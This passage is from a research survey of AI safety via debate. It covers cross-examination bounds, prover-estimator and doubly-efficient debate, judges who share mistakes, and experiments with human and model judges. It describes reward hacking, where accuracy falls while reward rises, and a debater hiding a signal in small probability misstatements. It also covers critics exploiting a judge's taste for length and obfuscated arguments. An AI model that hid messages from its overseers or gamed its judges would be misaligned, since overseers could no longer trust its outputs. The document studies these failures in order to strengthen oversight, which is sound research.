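| 2: gate 1 AND not in use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: owned AND confirmed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4: gate 2 AND gate 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, Alice's outputs for gates 2 and 4 are correct given her false output for gate 1, so Bob points to gate 1. The judge reads Alice's 0 and the two inputs, "backed up" (0) and "temporary" (1). Gate 1 is an OR gate, so it should output 1, and Bob wins. In the second version, Bob points to gate 2, where Alice wrote 0 although both inputs are 1.

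Writing a false output would not help Alice. Bob could point to the first gate, in order, whose output is false. The inputs to that gate are all correct, so the judge can see the error. If Alice is right about the answer and writes every output truthfully, every gate Bob could point to passes the check.

Naming one of four gates takes two bits. The judge reads those, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of five. In general,

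DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where the size is the number of gates. This small circuit has only five inputs, so cross-examination saves nothing compared with reading them all, and the walk needs only four bits.

The advantage appears with large circuits. In a circuit of 2^40 gates, about 1.1 trillion, Alice writes 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. Bob names a gate in 40 bits, and the judge reads those and three more, 43 bits in total. Doubling the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads. For a circuit a million gates deep, the walk would take 1,000,001 bits.

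The idea comes from *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates between people about confusing physics problems. Dishonest debaters exploited vague wording by claiming, when challenged, to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with one another. A dishonest debater then had to either settle every detail in advance, which gave the opponent a fixed target, or risk inconsistent answers. Alice commits herself in a similar way by writing down every gate before Bob replies.

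The copies can answer questions about any part of their commitment, so they never have to write it out in full, and it can be exponentially large. Barnes and colleagues say that this extends debate in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

### Checking the judge's own reasoning

Cross-examination can also reduce how much the judge must read in a debate that already works. Suppose the judge would normally read a long transcript and reach a verdict by a calculation that a circuit of m gates can perform. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of that calculation and Bob points to an error. The judge then needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, about a million, that is 23 bits.

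Repeating the cross-examination on the new judge doesn't reduce the reading any further. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and cross-examining a circuit of that size requires reading ℓ + 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove their main result:

PSPACE/poly = the functions with DQC(f) ≤ O(log n).

The "/poly" means that the computer may also use a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length. O(log n) means at most a constant times log n.

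The proof that every function in PSPACE/poly needs only O(log n) reads starts with the debate that Irving and colleagues' theorem provides. The judge in that debate runs in polynomial time, so a circuit with n^a gates, for some constant a, can perform its calculation. Cross-examination reduces the number of bits the judge must read to about the logarithm of the circuit's size, which is log(n^a) = a log n.

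Conversely, suppose a judge reads a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. There are fewer than n^a places it could look, so its whole reading plan fits in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice. Skipping the rounds that the judge never reads leaves at most n^a rounds. The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, and such debates solve only problems in PSPACE/poly.

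The number of bits the judge must read grows with the exponent a, so it depends on the problem. For a million-bit input, cross-examination requires 63 bits if the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, which is still very little compared with a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of this size takes only about 20 queries however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound.

### A link to circuit size

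If cross-examination always works with log₂(size) + 3 bits, a function that requires the judge to read more bits than that must have a larger circuit. So if DQC(f) is at least log₂ n + c, every circuit for f has at least 2^(c−3) × n gates, which is 8n when c = 6.

Most functions need circuits of exponential size, but it is extremely hard to prove that any particular one needs a large circuit. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best lower bounds at the start of the year as about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and 3.1n for circuits that may use any two-input gate. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports a later improvement of the second bound to 3.5n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore pointed out that proving a debate query complexity of log₂ n + 6 for an explicit function would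 be a breakthrough. Cross-examination works for any two-input gates, so even log₂ n + 5, which implies a lower bound of 4n, would have exceeded the best known bound for those circuits.

These records were broken in November 2026. In a paper about matrix multiplication, an OpenAI model proved a *superlinear* lower bound, one that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n, for *element distinctness*, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), the company had not pointed out the result, and the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked proof that the bound applies to circuits with any two-input gates. Such circuits need on the order of n(log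 n)^η gates for some positive η, whose value the proof does not give. A bound of log₂ n + 6 on how much the judge must read still implies 8n gates, but 8n is no longer a record. To set a new one, the term added to log₂ n would have to grow with n.

A function that needs a large circuit may still be easy to debate. One example is deciding whether a list of 1,024 items, each 1,024 bits long, contains a repeat. The list has about a million bits. The debater who claims there is a repeat names the positions of two equal items, which takes 20 bits. The opponent then names a place where the two items differ, which takes 10 bits, and the judge reads the two bits there. If they are equal, the first debater wins. The judge reads 32 bits in total, and every protocol needs at least 21.

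### What the judge must already know

Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads. In the example with 2^40 gates, the judge also has to know which two gates feed the one that Bob names, and whether that gate is AND or OR. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone knows the circuit, so this knowledge adds nothing to the count. If the circuit has a regular structure, the judge might be able to work out the connections from a short rule. Otherwise the judge would need a trustworthy plan of a trillion gates.

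The function f is also fixed before the debate begins. In the earlier example of an overseer with unrelated verdicts on 2^20 situations, DQC(f) is at most 20, because the overseer can identify the situation by reading 20 bits. DQC(f) measures only how much the overseer reads about one situation. A learner would still need 1,048,576 bits to learn the overseer's verdicts on all of them.

Debate can make it easy to check what follows from the overseer's existing judgments. A plan with a thousand steps might require a thousand human judgments, such as whether each message to a customer is honest enough. If the debaters know how the overseer would judge each message, Bob can point to the one Alice misdescribed, and the overseer judges only that message. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives protocols in which the number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the computation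 is.

Bob can find the disputed message only by predicting how the overseer would judge it, and that prediction has to come from earlier feedback or the debaters' prior. If the overseer has never decided whether a temporary file may be deleted without a backup, cross-examining the deletion rule can't settle the question. The debate can only bring the question to the overseer, who has to decide it.

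The debaters also learn little from each debate. In the example with 2^40 gates, the judge reads 43 bits, but these come from the debaters and the input, so the debaters learn nothing new from them about what the overseer wants. They can learn that only from the verdict, which carries at most one bit, like any yes-or-no label.

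## Debate with fallible judges and limited debaters

The results on how little a judge must read assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge answers every question correctly. Real debaters have limited computing power, and real judges hesitate, disagree with one another and share blind spots.

### Honest debaters with limited computation

In the original game, an honest debater may have to search an exponentially large tree of arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, changed the rules so that debating honestly takes little more computation than doing the task. For a task that a person could check in T steps, some of which need human judgment, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments the judge makes does not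 grow with T.

One example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Alice writes out a justification for every clause, Bob names one step that fails, and the judge checks only that step, as in cross-examination.

The debaters predict the judge's rulings from what they already know about people, so only the judge's actual rulings take up human time. After training, no human judges the debates, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

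The drawback is that Alice must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large piece of software, she must document how and why every part works. If a person would need a trillion steps to check the argument, Alice has to write all of them.

### Judgments that vary

When people would answer the same question differently, Alice has to state how likely a "yes" is. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the result is close to 75%. If Bob accepts it, the debaters randomly draw an answer, with a 75% chance of "yes", and continue the debate. Both contribute to the draw, so neither can control it.

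A poll cannot detect a very small misstatement, and small misstatements can add up. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 1,000 judgments are all favourable, and each has a 99.9% chance of being favourable. The plan then has only a 37% chance of being acceptable. If Alice states 100% for every judgment, the plan looks certain to pass, although each statement is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

The theorem therefore requires a stable answer. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. For the plan above, K is more than 600. For a majority vote over 1,000 judgments that each have a 75% chance of being favourable, K is only about 3.5, because the majority will very likely stay favourable until the probabilities have fallen by nearly 25 percentage points.

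The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T. In the published protocol it is about 20 million times K², so the result shows how the number scales but does not give a practical budget. The theorem guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning a single debate, and raising that to 95% would take a majority vote over about 65 debates.

Polls need some tolerance for error, and Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that wins with correct verdicts while signalling something the judge never asked about. On steps that are truly 50–50, for example, Alice could state 50.1% to signal "yes" and 49.9% to signal "no". Each step would carry about 0.000003 bits, but after a million steps an observer who counted the outcomes could guess the signal with 98% accuracy. With K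 = 1, a poll would tolerate misstatements of this size. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also test for a consistent bias over many rounds, which makes the signalling harder but gives the judge more work.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by breaking the question into parts and following one path. This allows *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people.

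In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could recount each half of the range. Suppose instead that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a standard test that the number is not prime, but they don't know its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he picks a range at random and Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue this way, he has a one in a million chance of picking the range that contains the factor six times in a row.

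*Prover–estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, lets Bob express this kind of uncertainty. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the original theorem. At each level:

1. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
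2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice wins points if she named the direction of Bob's error correctly and loses points if she named the wrong one. The number of points depends on how far Bob's earlier probability differs from what the new ones imply.
4. Alice chooses the subclaim to examine next.

At the last level, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that his estimate for one of them is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. Obfuscation therefore no longer gives her an advantage, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

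Even if all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and insist that exactly one is false, so that the whole claim fails. Bob is completely wrong about the claim but only 10 percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so Alice has little to win. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if the argument has *ρ-stability*, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. If the conclusion needs only a majority and two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is 4 however many subclaims there are.

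This condition excludes arguments that depend on every one of many steps, as mathematical proofs usually do. Bob can beat such an argument even if it is correct, so the protocol may reject true claims. Bob can still win against false claims, so this does not make the protocol unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

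The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy has to fit the particular Alice it faces. The bound on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. To show that a good strategy exists, the proof uses a procedure that consults the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

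### The cost of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it, and she names 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support the assumption, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error, without knowing anything about the papers.

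If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim could change the majority, and Bob's chance of picking a false claim could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses. Sensitivity is the number ρ for which Bob's best way of sampling has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim. ρ is about 3.9 in the first case and 50 in the second. It is equivalent to the stability parameter of prover–estimator debate.

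The debate continues on the claim Bob picked, for d levels, and the judge rules on the last claim. A false answer therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, it loses at least one debate in 1,024 on average, so about 3,100 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. With 99 subclaims at every level, the full argument would contain 9.5 billion judgments. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

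No protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. On any question whose best breakdown has sensitivity ρ at each level, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d judgments. Because this bound counts Bob's work as well as the judge's, it is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes only a constant number of judgments but Bob has to predict judgments through the whole argument.

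### Judges who share a mistake

All these protocols define correctness by the judge's answers. A perfect debate therefore establishes what the judge would have concluded after making every judgment in the task. If the reviewer does not know that two drugs interact, Bob can produce a reference describing the interaction, and the reviewer can then rule correctly. But if the reviewer would also misread the reference, the debate ends in the wrong verdict.

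*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates debate from the procedure it is meant to imitate, which specifies what to ask the human judges and how to combine their answers. Debate can make the result match what this procedure would have produced, but someone still has to show that the procedure is safe despite its judges' systematic errors.

Debaters can also steer towards questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its messages to customers are honest enough, and the judge reliably rejects ten acceptable messages. The judge is 99% accurate, but Bob can win every time by pointing to one of those ten. If the errors were random, polling more raters would correct them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-generated research, in which optimisation concentrates mistakes where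 human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

A stable argument can tolerate some systematic errors by the judge. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, the judge can wrongly dismiss any 16 of them and still find a majority in support. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether a protocol can work in general when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions.

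Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three language models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. If the correlation between three judges' errors is 0.8, pooling them reduces the variance of the error by only 13%.

### Questioning a single model

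A user usually faces one model, as in consultancy. One model is enough for some tasks, although the earlier result shows that some problems need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations whose answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. A false answer then implies many false judgments, so spot checks have a good chance of finding one.

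Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, let the human checker make mistakes too. The checker keeps asking for details and checking them, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the checker can limit the probability of ever accepting one, whatever the model says.

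Every additional check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. Suppose an organiser is checking a conference schedule against 20 requirements, and a faulty schedule violates only one. A randomly chosen check misses the fault 95% of the time, so it takes 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. If the organiser wrongly rejects a correct entry once in 100 checks, a good schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time. Checking all 20 requirements in turn would be better. But if every faulty schedule violated at least five, 11 random checks would be enough, and a good schedule would pass them all 90% of the time.

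Small checks can therefore succeed where one large check is too demanding, but only if somebody can establish how likely each small check is to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues derive this probability from the structure of the task, such as the number of requirements. Many questions about an overseer's values have no such structure. Zhang and colleagues' simulations also had no human participants. A second language model did the checking, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

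### Experiments with human judges

The main experiments use short, free-form debates, so they test the general idea of debate more than the protocols above. In the early ones, judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Carro and colleagues report that short debates did not help at first. Michael and colleagues then found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues extended this result to language models in 2024, and got better results when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Kenton and others found mixed results in 2024 when the judge could see everything.

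*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier work on simple scalable oversight protocols and finds that some early successes were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues on unfamiliar scientific topics gave the debaters no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each participant judged one case before and after. The table adds their results for model judges without any instructed beliefs:

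| Judge | Help | Accuracy alone | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

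The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but it is from a baseline that was worse than guessing. With about 90 judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. More confident people were right more often. In a larger pool of people who had seen debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of roughly the most confident quarter. Discussing the case after the debate did not help people further.

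Debate sometimes reinforced a false belief. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose after debate, from 4% to 20%.

Rhetoric can sway human judges even when debaters stick to the facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. A side was therefore about 17 points more likely to win when it used the technique than when its opponent did. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers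 kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one language model.

### Experiments with model judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps a weaker judge who can see the whole problem. In debate, a strong model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, only the proposer spoke. They scored judges by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and does not reward approving every solution.

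| Task | Debaters and judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

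In the programming results, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the theory, in which Bob has to find a flaw and the judge has to recognise it. The gap in problem-solving does not explain the results, since the second pair has a wider gap than the first but gained nothing.

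In these experiments, nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. This doesn't fit the theory well, since debate is supposed to get much of its power from following a dispute through many levels. The solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full, which may have left little for later rounds to uncover.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

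A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the learner can learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 67% of the problems itself. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although its reward kept rising. With a critic trained to refute its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference.

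The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, exploitation began sooner, but adding a rebuttal by the first model made up for this. An extra round had not helped in the tests without training.

Debaters still had an incentive to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a valid objection. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.
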